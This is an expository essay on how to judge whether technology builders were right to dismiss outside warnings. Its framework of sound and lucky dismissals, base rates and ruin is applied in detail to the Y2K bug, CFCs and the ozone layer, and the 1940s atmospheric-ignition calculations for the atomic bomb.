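# When technology builders were right to dismiss outside warnings

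## What makes the dismissal of a warning right

People who build a technology often reject warnings about it, and sometimes they turn out to be right. Physicists on the American atomic bomb project considered whether the explosion might set fire to the air, concluded that it would not, and tested the bomb in 1945 without the air igniting. Other well-known cases involve the year 2000 computer bug, particle colliders, genetic engineering, nuclear power, mobile phones and, more recently, AI programs that write text.

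When someone raises a fear about a new technology, people often cite these episodes and reply that the last technology was feared too, and nothing happened. That may be a good reply, but it depends on whether the builders had decent reasons for their confidence at the time, and on whether nothing happened because other people took the fear seriously and acted on it.

### Builders and outsiders

A *builder* is a person or organisation that develops a technology, or works in the field that develops it. An *outside warning* is a claim, by people who are not building the technology, that it will cause some stated harm. A *dismissal* is a builder's public rejection of the warning, either in words or by carrying on as before.

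Insiders and outsiders are often hard to separate, because several famous warnings came from builders. In July 1974 the molecular biologist Paul Berg and a group of colleagues published a letter asking scientists to voluntarily hold off on two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources. One type would give bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria carry. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had worked out how to clone genes, also signed the letter. AI has a current example. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported in July that these workers, including senior executives, had asked the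 US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that it is an oversimplification to say confidence in a technology rises steadily the closer people are to it, and the space shuttle shows why. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman collected estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100. Managers said 1 in 100,000, which would let NASA launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's own engineers at its Marshall center put it at 1 in 300. All of these people were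 builders, so when somebody reports that "the builders" dismissed a warning, it helps to know which ones did and whether the people nearest the hardware agreed.

### Four outcomes

A warning can be true or false, and people can heed or dismiss it, which gives four combinations. A warning counts as true here if the harm would occur without precautions.

| | People heed the warning | Builders dismiss the warning and nobody else acts |
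|---|---|---|
| **The warning is true** | Precautions prevent the harm or shrink it | The harm arrives |
| **The warning is false** | People pay for protection against a harm that was never coming | Nothing happens, at no cost |

Most writing about technological risk concerns two mistakes, ignoring a true warning and acting on a false one. Steffen Foss Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency volume, use "false negative" for cases where early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. In the description of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur lists the consequences of acting on a false warning: wasted money, needless fright, and regulators with less credibility when the next risk appears.

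A stricter term applies when governments heed a warning. A *regulatory false positive* is a rule that authorities imposed against a risk that later evidence shows, with high confidence, did not exist. Hansen and Tickner define "high confidence" as at least 67%, on a scale they take from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They do not count a decision to study a risk further, since that restricts nobody. They put cases where the evidence is too thin or too disputed for a verdict in a separate category, "the jury is still out". They complain that people often count these cases as false alarms, mistaking a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. The complaint is fair, and it means some warnings will fit none of the four boxes for decades.

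A *false alarm* here means a warning of a harm that would not have occurred even without precautions. Disaster forecasters use the term more broadly, for any event that does not occur after a warning, which is the definition in *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings. That definition works well enough for weather, because a storm warning has no effect on the storm. But people who hear a warning about a technology can prevent the harm by changing the technology, and under the forecasters' definition that would still be a false alarm.

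The *preparedness paradox* applies where those two definitions differ. Successful precautions remove the evidence that anybody needed them, so a true warning that people heeded can later look just like a false one.

### The man with the revolver

The bottom right box of the table, where the warning is false and the builders ignore it, contains two very different sorts of people, though all of them seem to have been right.

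A man loads one round into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and puts the barrel to his head. A friend warns him that he will be killed, but he pulls the trigger anyway and survives. Five in six such men live, and each can say afterwards that the friend was wrong. They were all still wrong to ignore him, because each knowingly took a one-in-six chance of death for nothing. A second man checks that all six chambers are empty before he puts the gun to his head and pulls the trigger. His friend, who did not see him check, gives the same warning, and an onlooker across the room could not tell him from the first man.

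The second man's dismissal was *sound*, meaning that the evidence he had at the time justified it. The first man's was *lucky*, because no harm followed even though the evidence at the time did not justify it. Whether a dismissal was justified when the builder made it is a separate question from whether harm occurred. A sound dismissal can even end badly, if nobody could reasonably have seen the danger.

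In his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*, the mathematician William Kingdon Clifford imagines a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford holds that the owner is just as guilty if the ship arrives safely. He applies the same rule to people who sound the alarm. In his other example, agitators make grave public accusations against their neighbours without looking into them. If the accusations turned out to be true, the accusers would say that they had been right after all and that perhaps people would believe them next time, but Clifford writes that they "would not be innocent, they would only be not found out." So a critic, like a builder, can be right by luck, and a true warning does not show that its author had grounds for it.

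People agree in principle that a decision should be judged by the thinking behind it, but they still let the outcome influence them. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but which kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the stated risk was the same and the instructions told them to judge the quality of the thinking. Across 140 matched pairs, they rated the successful version higher in 44% and the failed version higher in 9%, with the rest tied. Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision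 Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same effect. Readers are likely to be biased in the same way towards a builder who ignored a warning and succeeded.

Outcomes can still be useful evidence, and Baron and Hershey give two legitimate uses for them. If a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect bad reasoning. A judge can also estimate the odds from the results of many similar decisions, just as someone who draws enough cards from an unfamiliar deck will learn roughly how many are red.

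A run of successes has to be long to count for much against a warning. A rocket that fails once in 100 launches will get through its first twenty without a loss about four times in five, and one that fails once in 100,000 will nearly always do so. Twenty clean launches therefore barely help anyone choose between the shuttle engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Feynman found that NASA relied on this sort of record. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and officials accepted the erosion as safe because those flights came home. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three", since the gas had eaten only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. Feynman replied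 that the seals were never meant to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign of something nobody understood.

His example also shows how to tell a sound dismissal from a lucky one. The eroded seals and the engineers' estimates were evidence against the managers before the accident. A historian judging a dismissal has to go back to the evidence available at the time and read it, as far as possible, without considering the outcome.

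### The exact claim

The friend's warning turned out to be false. Had he said "you have a one-in-six chance of being killed", it would have been true, and the click would not have made it false. The exact claim matters so much because a small change of wording can reverse the verdict.

The same goes for critics of real technologies. "This will cause an epidemic" names a harm, and the claim has failed if the technology spreads for forty years without an epidemic. "This will be misused one day" gives no date or scale, so a single petty misuse confirms it and nothing can refute it. A critic may well make both claims in the same interview, and a builder who later points out that the epidemic never came has refuted only the first. Builders' replies need the same scrutiny, since "there is no danger" and "the danger is small enough to accept" need different evidence.

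Controversies also tend to bundle several disputes under one name, which makes a claim like "the critics of genetic engineering were wrong" too coarse to be true or false. *A Controversy On Tape* describes at least three disputes in the early argument over recombinant DNA: whether altered organisms could endanger public health, whether it was ethical to move genes across the boundary between species, and whether the technique would sooner or later lead to the genetic engineering of human beings. Decades of safe laboratory work bear heavily on the public health question. They have no bearing on the ethical question, which was never a prediction, and very little on the last, which was a prediction about what people would choose to do with the technique.

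Claims also take time to judge. Mazur worked from controversies of 1948 to 1971 because, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a notice of his book in *Resources*, a generation's distance and better knowledge make it possible to judge many of them. A verdict on a three-year-old warning deserves less weight than a verdict on a fifty-year-old one, particularly if the harm develops slowly.

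### Base rates and bounded harm

Someone who cannot judge a warning on its merits may rely on how often similar warnings prove true. That frequency is a *base rate*, and the group of warnings used to calculate it is the *reference class*.

Tornado warnings have a fairly clear base rate. *False alarms and close calls*, a study of how to score weather warnings, gives the false alarm rate for American tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76. The reference class is every tornado warning in the country that year, and about one in four was true. Even this scoring is open to argument, because counting each warning as a hit or a miss ignores close calls. Base rates are much harder to settle for warnings about technology, because nobody issues them in a standard form and people can define the reference class in many ways. It could be all health scares in newspapers, only warnings from scientists in the relevant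 field, or only warnings of global catastrophe. Each choice gives a different base rate (the published counts do vary), so people can pick the one that supports their argument.

A low base rate also doesn't justify ignoring a warning by itself. Three in four of those tornado warnings were false alarms, but it still made sense to go down to the cellar, because half an hour there is a small inconvenience and a tornado can be fatal. Whether to act on a warning depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, compared with the burden of the precaution.

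The size of the possible harm also matters because it affects whether society can recover from a mistake. A *bounded harm* is damage limited enough that society survives it and can correct the mistake. A bad drug or a collapsing bridge kills people, and afterwards engineers and regulators change the rules. A society that sometimes dismisses a true warning about a bounded harm suffers the damage but can learn from it. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, contrast this with "ruin", a loss that nobody can recover from, such as a gambler's last chip or the extinction of a species. Their central argument is that even a small risk of ruin becomes a near certainty if it is repeated often enough. If the man with the revolver spins and fires once a night, he is more likely dead than alive by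 the fourth night. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin on each attempt, any single attempt looks reasonable, but the chance of being ruined at least once in 10,000 attempts is about 63%, and it keeps rising with further attempts.

Taleb and colleagues go on to argue that ruin is infinitely bad, so no finite benefit can justify any real chance of it, and that whoever proposes the risky action must bear the burden of proof. Almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster, so this argument would rule out nearly everything unless it excluded dangers that are merely imaginable. They exclude these by treating some risks as practically zero, because the earth has come through trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But deciding which risks are practically zero takes the same ordinary evidence that builders and critics were already arguing over. Their call for severe limits on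 genetically modified crops remains contested for this reason. The distinction between bounded harm and ruin is useful even without treating ruin as infinitely bad. People can dismiss warnings of bounded harm and rely on luck a few times, because they will survive to learn from it if their luck fails, but nobody would survive ruin to learn from it.

### The questions for each case

Judging any one dismissal comes down to five questions.

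1. What exactly did the warning claim, including how large the harm would be and how soon it would come?
2. Who made the claim, and how close were they to the work?
3. On what grounds did builders dismiss it, and did they have those grounds at the time or find them later?
4. What happened?
5. What would have happened without precautions?

The first four questions have answers in documents, at least in principle. The fifth is about what would have happened under different circumstances, and people have argued hardest about it in the case of the year 2000 computer bug.

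## The Year 2000 bug and the problem of disasters that were prevented

Computer storage was expensive in the 1960s and 1970s, so programmers saved space by writing the year with two digits, such as 98 for 1998. In the year 2000, a program built this way would read 00 as 1900. It would calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old, and a loan that ran over the new year would appear to end before it began. Programmers generally assumed that their software would have been replaced by then, but banks and governments were still running a lot of it in the 1990s. People called the fault the millennium bug, or Y2K.

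Some insiders saw the problem early. In 1986 the computer scientist Ross Anderson worked at a bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit dates. Anderson (1999) recalls in *The Millennium Bug* that his boss warned the bank's leaders that the software would start to fail in 1999, beginning with 180-day deposits. The board had already approved the plan, so the leaders refused to change it, and his boss resigned. The bank was wrong to dismiss this internal warning and later had to spend a fortune on repairs.

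By the late 1990s people worried about much more than accounting software. Lifts, vehicles and factory equipment contained embedded chips that might also depend on dates, and one failure might set off others. Many forecasters expected severe economic damage, and the most extreme predicted "the end of the world as we know it". Experts were unsure. In July 1998 Anderson told the departments of Cambridge University that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as power cuts lasting more than 48 hours, and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. Two years earlier he had bought a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well, partly because of the bug.

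The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the problem. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives two estimates of the worldwide cost: $320 billion from International Data Corporation, a research firm, and $500 billion from a Newsweek journalist. It adds that the real cost may never be known.

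Very little went wrong when the year 2000 began. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, says that the worst computer failure reported in Australia or New Zealand that night was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. Bruce McConnell, who directed the international body coordinating the repairs, had predicted few problems but still called the result "better than I expected", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anticipated Computer Chaos Is a No-Show* (2000).

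### The preparedness paradox

Little went wrong when the year 2000 began, and many people concluded that the warning had been a false alarm. But John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House effort, argues in USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that little went wrong because the repairs had worked. The outcome is consistent with both explanations, a problem known as the preparedness paradox.

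The quiet night is only weak evidence that the warning was false. Suppose someone thinks the warning is equally likely to be true or false, and that if it is true, the repairs have a 90% chance of preventing the harm. Since a false warning would always be followed by a quiet night, the probability that the warning was true should fall only from 50% to about 47% after one. If the repairs were certain to work, it should not fall at all.

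The paradox protects people who gave false warnings, because they can credit the precautions when nothing goes wrong, although people usually describe it as unfair to those whose warnings were true. Quiggin argues that managers understood this in advance. A manager who proposed to wait and repair whatever broke would gain little by being right, and would face blame and perhaps a lawsuit if something failed. Repairing everything was safe whether or not the threat was real, because people would take the absence of trouble as proof of success. Few people had a reason to check afterwards. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but its government's 17-page report on the programme did not weigh the benefits against the costs.

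Better evidence can come from comparing places that took precautions with places that didn't, looking for partial failures, testing the mechanism directly, and seeing what happens when people lift the precautions.

### Places that took no precautions

When a country escapes harm, that is much stronger evidence against the warning if the country was unprotected. If an unprotected country would have had only a one-in-ten chance of escaping harm had the warning been true, its escape should reduce the probability that the warning was true from 50% to about 9%.

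Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the scare in 1999, relies heavily on this kind of comparison. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and with months to go its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern European countries ignored the problem almost entirely. Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Quiggin recalls similar advice about Russia in *Y2K*, an essay he wrote 25 years after the event. None of these countries suffered serious disruption. American small businesses also did well, although surveys had found many of them unready. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have fixed failures as they appeared, and saved the expensive checking for the few systems that had to run without interruption.

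Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries and firms had more protection than it seemed. Small firms mostly buy their software, so a supplier that repaired a product also protected customers who had done nothing. Some defenders compared this to herd immunity. Multinational companies also carried out repairs abroad. Motorola, for example, paid overtime to support paging and radio networks in Italy over the new year, according to the press article *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*. The Senate committee adds that many late starters turned their computers' clocks back or had staff ready to run things by hand.

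Late starters also paid much less for the same work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which McConnell directed, reports that business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code to repair in 1996, and that the cost later fell to a few cents as automatic tools improved. A country could therefore spend very little and still repair a lot of code. But the Center also compared 50 countries' spending, adjusted for how many automated systems each had, and found that it ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Cheaper repairs might account for much of that 159-fold difference, but probably not all of it.

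Quiggin finds the reply hard to reconcile with the original warning. If safety required engineers to check vast numbers of individual devices, Italy could not have relied on America's work, and if it could, Australia could have done the same. The Center answers that the early testers found serious risks in only a small number of situations, so the late starters knew where to look. This is a fair defence of the early testers, since somebody had to go first, but it also implies that most of the devices people worried about were never dangerous.

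A comparison like this is convincing only if the unprepared places were as exposed as the prepared ones and lacked protection. Quiggin makes a good case that Italy was exposed, because computers were widespread there, and less advanced countries should have had more of the old software most at risk. But unprepared places are less likely to lack protection when everyone buys the same products, and sometimes there is no unprotected place to compare.

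### Partial failures

If a warning is true and the precautions are imperfect, some of the harm should still occur. The eroded seals on the space shuttle were a partial failure that appeared years before the Challenger accident.

Many small failures occurred in 2000. The Senate committee lists delayed Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies, faults in emergency telephone systems and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. According to the Los Angeles Times (2000), the most significant American mishap to surface on the first day was the temporary malfunction of a government reconnaissance satellite. In Sheffield, some pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Such an error is easier to miss than a power cut and can seriously harm the people affected.

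Official counts probably missed many such failures, because companies and governments had no reason to advertise them. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had reported some. In surveys before the new year, more than 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, but the public had heard of almost none. So the bug was real and common, and companies could usually fix it before anyone outside noticed.

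Quiggin also used the record of 1999 to forecast failures in 2000. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, when many organisations started their 2000 financial year, which implied roughly twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero. This was reasonable, but the forecast was better for accounting software than for embedded chips, because a chip that fails only when its own clock reaches 2000 gives no sign of trouble in 1999.

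Partial failures can show that a danger is real and give some idea of the harm it does when precautions fail. They cannot show how much harm the precautions prevented, because a hundred glitches that staff fix one at a time may be much easier to handle than the same faults all at once. An absence of partial failures is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed and reported them.

### Testing the mechanism

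Engineers could find out before the new year whether a machine would fail by setting its clock forward or reading its code. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to a failure rate of 0.001% for embedded chips, according to the Senate committee. Forecasts a year earlier had been 2–3%, at least 2,000 times as high. Quiggin argues that the chips were mostly safe because many devices lose the date whenever someone changes the battery, so a device that needed the right date to work would have broken down long before 2000.

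Anderson tested his forecast at Cambridge University, which had about 7,000 staff in more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, with particle accelerators and medical scanners as well as ordinary offices. Each department listed its systems, identified the critical ones, and either tested them or asked the supplier. Most were fine, and staff could deal with most of the faulty ones by resetting the date. A few needed replacing, including radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three intruder alarms, but Anderson found none that would have caused a catastrophe if the university had ignored it until January. If an electronic door failed, somebody could fit an ordinary metal lock in half an hour. He concluded that a small business owner who did nothing about the bug was probably acting rationally.

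He published this on 11 December 1999, three weeks before anyone knew the outcome, and he had evidence from a wide range of real systems. His dismissal of the warnings was sound for small businesses. He did not extend it to large banks, because he knew of systems that a bank needed for trading and could not repair quickly. He still thought that a well-known company might collapse.

Engineers who worked on large systems did find serious faults. In a lecture, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) says "heroics" by some of the people involved made the consequences much better than they would otherwise have been. A commenter on Quiggin's later essay, who says he worked on laboratory software at the time, describes faults that would have affected a company testing samples for millions of patients in Queensland. Nobody seems to have checked his account, but it fits what everyone agreed about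 how old software handled dates.

Direct tests can settle in advance whether a particular part will fail, but they are less good at showing how parts will affect one another. Some people in the electricity industry told Anderson that the central systems would be easy to fix and the remote equipment would not. Others said the opposite, because nobody could test the central systems before 1 January 2000.

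The year 2000 warning was partly right. Old business software would have failed in large organisations, and repairing it prevented real harm, although nobody can say how much. But embedded chips were not going to bring down power, transport and communications. The Senate committee defends the spending by citing the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999, while Quiggin says the evidence against it was decisive by the middle of 1999. Both could be right about much of the spending, because a bank that needed years to repair its software had to start before then.

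### The ozone layer

No comparison was possible for the ozone layer, because there is only one atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the warning. Governments eventually agreed to restrict CFCs, most importantly in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and production largely stopped. Someone who knew only that the ozone layer did not collapse might think the manufacturers had been right.

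The other evidence is strongly against them. Laboratory measurements and observations of the atmosphere confirmed the chemistry, and some of the damage did occur, since a hole in the ozone layer now opens over Antarctica each year. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world that never regulated these gases and in which production grew by 3% a year. That world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics fell to almost nothing by 2058. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes in summer.

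These numbers depend on the model and on its assumption that CFC production would grow 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. People might well have stopped using CFCs once the damage became obvious, but that would have been a precaution too, only a later one. The simulation estimates what would have happened with no precautions at all, which determines whether the warning was true. Its chemistry also had independent support, which the year 2000 forecasts about embedded chips never had.

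### Lifting the precautions

The remaining test is to remove a precaution and see whether the harm appears. If it does, the precaution was probably preventing it. A few Y2K repairs are due to expire, which would provide this test without anyone removing them. Instead of adding two digits to every date, some programmers chose a "pivot year" and set the software to read any lower number as a year in the 2000s. With a pivot of 30, 29 means 2029 and 30 means 1930. The Senate committee warned that this software might fail again as its pivot year approached. Such failures would confirm that the original fault was real, but they would come at different times in different systems, so they could not show what would have happened if every system had failed together.

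If people lift a precaution and no harm appears, that is good evidence against the warning, provided the harm would appear quickly and somebody is watching for it. It is weaker evidence about harms that take decades to appear, like many cancers. People also tend to relax rules they already believe are unnecessary, and they may stay careful after a rule is gone. The guidelines on recombinant DNA were relaxed, which allows this kind of test. But safety rules for reactors have largely stayed in force, so any judgment about what they prevent has to rest mainly on other evidence.

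## Atmospheric ignition and the Castle Bravo test

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met at the University of California, Berkeley, to work on the theory of an atomic bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and five others among those present. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote the summary.

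The bomb they were planning would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller was more interested in fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Enrico Fermi had suggested in 1941 that the heat of a fission explosion might set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. At Berkeley, Teller asked whether it might also set off fusion in the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release a lot of energy. If that energy heated the surrounding nitrogen enough, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

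The physicists had to answer Teller by calculation before the first explosion, because they could not wait for partial failures or compare Earth's atmosphere with another one.

### The first answer

Bethe described what happened next in a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer thought it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other. He found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and he thought this soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, whose more detailed work settled the question for Bethe. By the first test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, Bethe worried only that a part he had helped design might fail and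 the bomb would fizzle. Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve the tension.

Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, give a less reassuring account. They report, from Compton's memoirs, that he and Oppenheimer discussed the danger at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and concluded that they needed more experiments to rule it out. Before Trinity, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Without those data, Wiescher and Langanke write, the Manhattan Project physicists could not call ignition impossible.

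Bethe was remembering events from almost fifty years earlier, and he had done the original calculation himself, so his certainty needs independent support. The best support is an article he published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists eight months after Trinity. An atomic bomb also has to heat a lot of inert material, such as its casing and firing mechanism, so Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the surrounding air at about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there the important nuclear reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. He calculated that these reactions were at least 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) times slower than an explosion.

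Readers had asked him why stars can keep burning if air cannot. He answered that a star is so large that its radiation takes a very long time to escape, so the centre stays hot. A bomb heats only a small volume, and the radiation quickly carries the energy away. He treated the comparison as supplementary evidence and admitted that it had a weakness, because astronomers knew the temperatures inside stars only from theory.

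Most of this physics was older than the bomb project. Wiescher and Langanke note that in 1938 Teller and George Gamow worked out how to calculate reaction rates inside stars, and that Bethe presented his own theory of how stars burn hydrogen. So the group that met at Berkeley included some of the people best qualified to judge the danger, and they already had the methods to do it.

### The calculation in LA-602

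In 1946 Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report usually known as LA-602. It stayed classified until 1979.

They start from the condition that a nuclear fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. So they calculated both rates over a wide range of temperatures and divided one by the other. They called the result the safety factor:

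*safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second*

If the factor is above 1, the region cools and the reaction dies out; if it is below 1, the region gets hotter and the reaction can spread.

For the gain, they considered the fusion of two nuclei of nitrogen-14, the common form of nitrogen, into magnesium and a helium nucleus:

*nitrogen-14 + nitrogen-14 → magnesium-24 + helium-4 + 17.7 MeV*

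An MeV is a million electronvolts, and chemical burning releases about one electronvolt per atom, so this reaction releases millions of times as much. The energy gained per second depends on the number of nitrogen nuclei, how often they collide, what fraction of collisions lead to fusion, and how much energy each fusion releases.

Only the third of these was unmeasured, so the paper assumed the worst case, in which every collision led to fusion if the nuclei had enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion. It gave the nuclei a cross section, or effective target area, of 2 barns (1 barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which is about their physical size. It also assumed that each fusion released the full 17.7 MeV, although some possible outcomes release less. These assumptions followed a deliberate policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable".

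The hot region loses energy mainly through its electrons. At these temperatures electrons break free of their atoms, and fast-moving nuclei pass energy to them. An electron that swerves as it passes a nucleus gives off X-rays, a process called bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Cool air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes from the hot region and can no longer help nitrogen nuclei fuse.

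At lower temperatures the loss is thousands of times the gain, because few nuclei have enough energy to fuse. As the air gets hotter, more of them fuse and the safety factor falls. It is lowest, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Even there, the air loses energy 60% faster than it gains it. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls the steep fall in the factor the only disquieting feature of the result.

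A 60% margin would be thin on its own, but *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a recent walk-through of the report on the forum LessWrong, describes several further protections. The worst temperature is about 100,000 times the one Bethe gave for air around a bomb. A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air to that temperature, because the helium nuclei from the reaction travel an average of 57 metres before they collide with a nucleus, and a smaller ball of hot air would leak energy from its edges. Since about 99% of a fission bomb's energy comes out in forms that cannot do this heating, the Trinity bomb fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

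The hot air would also expand and cool. In a large enough ball of hot air, escaping X-rays would hit hot electrons and take still more energy from them. This inverse Compton effect could add as much as 340% to the margin.

LA-602 still did not claim to prove that ignition was impossible under all conditions. It left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way than it had assumed. It warned that even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination, and it said that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable.

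### How good the grounds were

The lowest safety factor in LA-602 was 1.6, which the physicists calculated by choosing values for every uncertain quantity that made ignition more likely. NASA's "safety factor of three" for the eroded shuttle seals was nearly twice as large, but it rested on damage that nobody understood. The size of a safety margin therefore means little unless we know how the people who calculated it handled what they did not know.

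Experiments later confirmed that the assumptions had been pessimistic. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator, partly to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told the young physicists involved what the measurements were for. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the results showed that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. The LessWrong walk-through cites later work suggesting that the cross section probably never exceeds 1 barn. If so, the assumed gain was at least twice the real one, and the lowest safety factor should have been above 3.

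These measurements and LA-602 both came too late to justify the Trinity test. The dismissal has to rest on what the physicists knew in July 1945, which was Bethe's calculation, Konopinski's work at Los Alamos and the general physics of stars. Nobody had the nitrogen data, as Wiescher and Langanke point out, but this mattered less than they suggest, because even if every collision is assumed to lead to fusion, more energy is lost than released. The dismissal was sound for a bomb of Trinity's size. Precautions do not explain the outcome, because nobody changed the bomb to make ignition less likely.

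The alarm also came from a builder. Teller raised it with other builders, who responded by doing the calculation. They returned to it as the bombs grew, because Trinity's 20-kiloton explosion was little evidence about the safety of a hydrogen bomb a thousand times more powerful, or of an explosion under water, where there is far more hydrogen. Bethe wrote in 1946 that a fresh and detailed check would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb, although he expected even future bombs to be safe in this respect. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb over the Arctic without igniting the air.

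### The three-in-a-million story

The best-known number in this episode comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton for American Weekly. According to her article, he said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". She wrote that he had decided not to go ahead with the bomb if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

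It is hard to see where either number could have come from. The physicist Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, and nothing from which to derive one. A safety factor of 1.6 means that the loss exceeds the gain if the physics is right. It cannot be converted into odds, because the report gives no figure for the chance that the physics is wrong.

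Bethe gave two different explanations for the number attributed to Compton. In 1976 he said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. When Kent asked him in 2000, through another physicist, he suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". Kent doubts the first explanation because Compton apparently never corrected an article that portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity. Kent's doubt seems justified, and Compton probably did say something like what Buck reported. Bethe suggested that Compton might have believed the number because he never saw Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's better one.

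If so, the decision is easier to defend in Bethe's case than in Compton's. Bethe had good grounds for thinking there was no danger, while Compton apparently thought there was a small one and approved the work anyway. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everybody amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Someone might accept that to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first, but Germany had surrendered two months before Trinity.

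The physicist H. C. Dudley revived the number in November 1975, when he retold the Buck interview in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists under the title "The Ultimate Catastrophe". His article set off an exchange of letters, and Bethe replied in 1976 that there was "no chance whatever" of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere. He agreed with Dudley that there must never be a nuclear war, but saw no need to argue for this with a false reason when there were many good ones.

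Bethe was clearly right about the physics, but the builders' language had given people some reason to think in terms of odds. Time quoted Bethe telling a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and LA-602 stated that a chain reaction was not "likely". Physicists often use such wording for things they do not expect to happen under any realistic conditions. A reader who does not know this habit will naturally ask how unlikely, and Compton's figure was the only answer in print.

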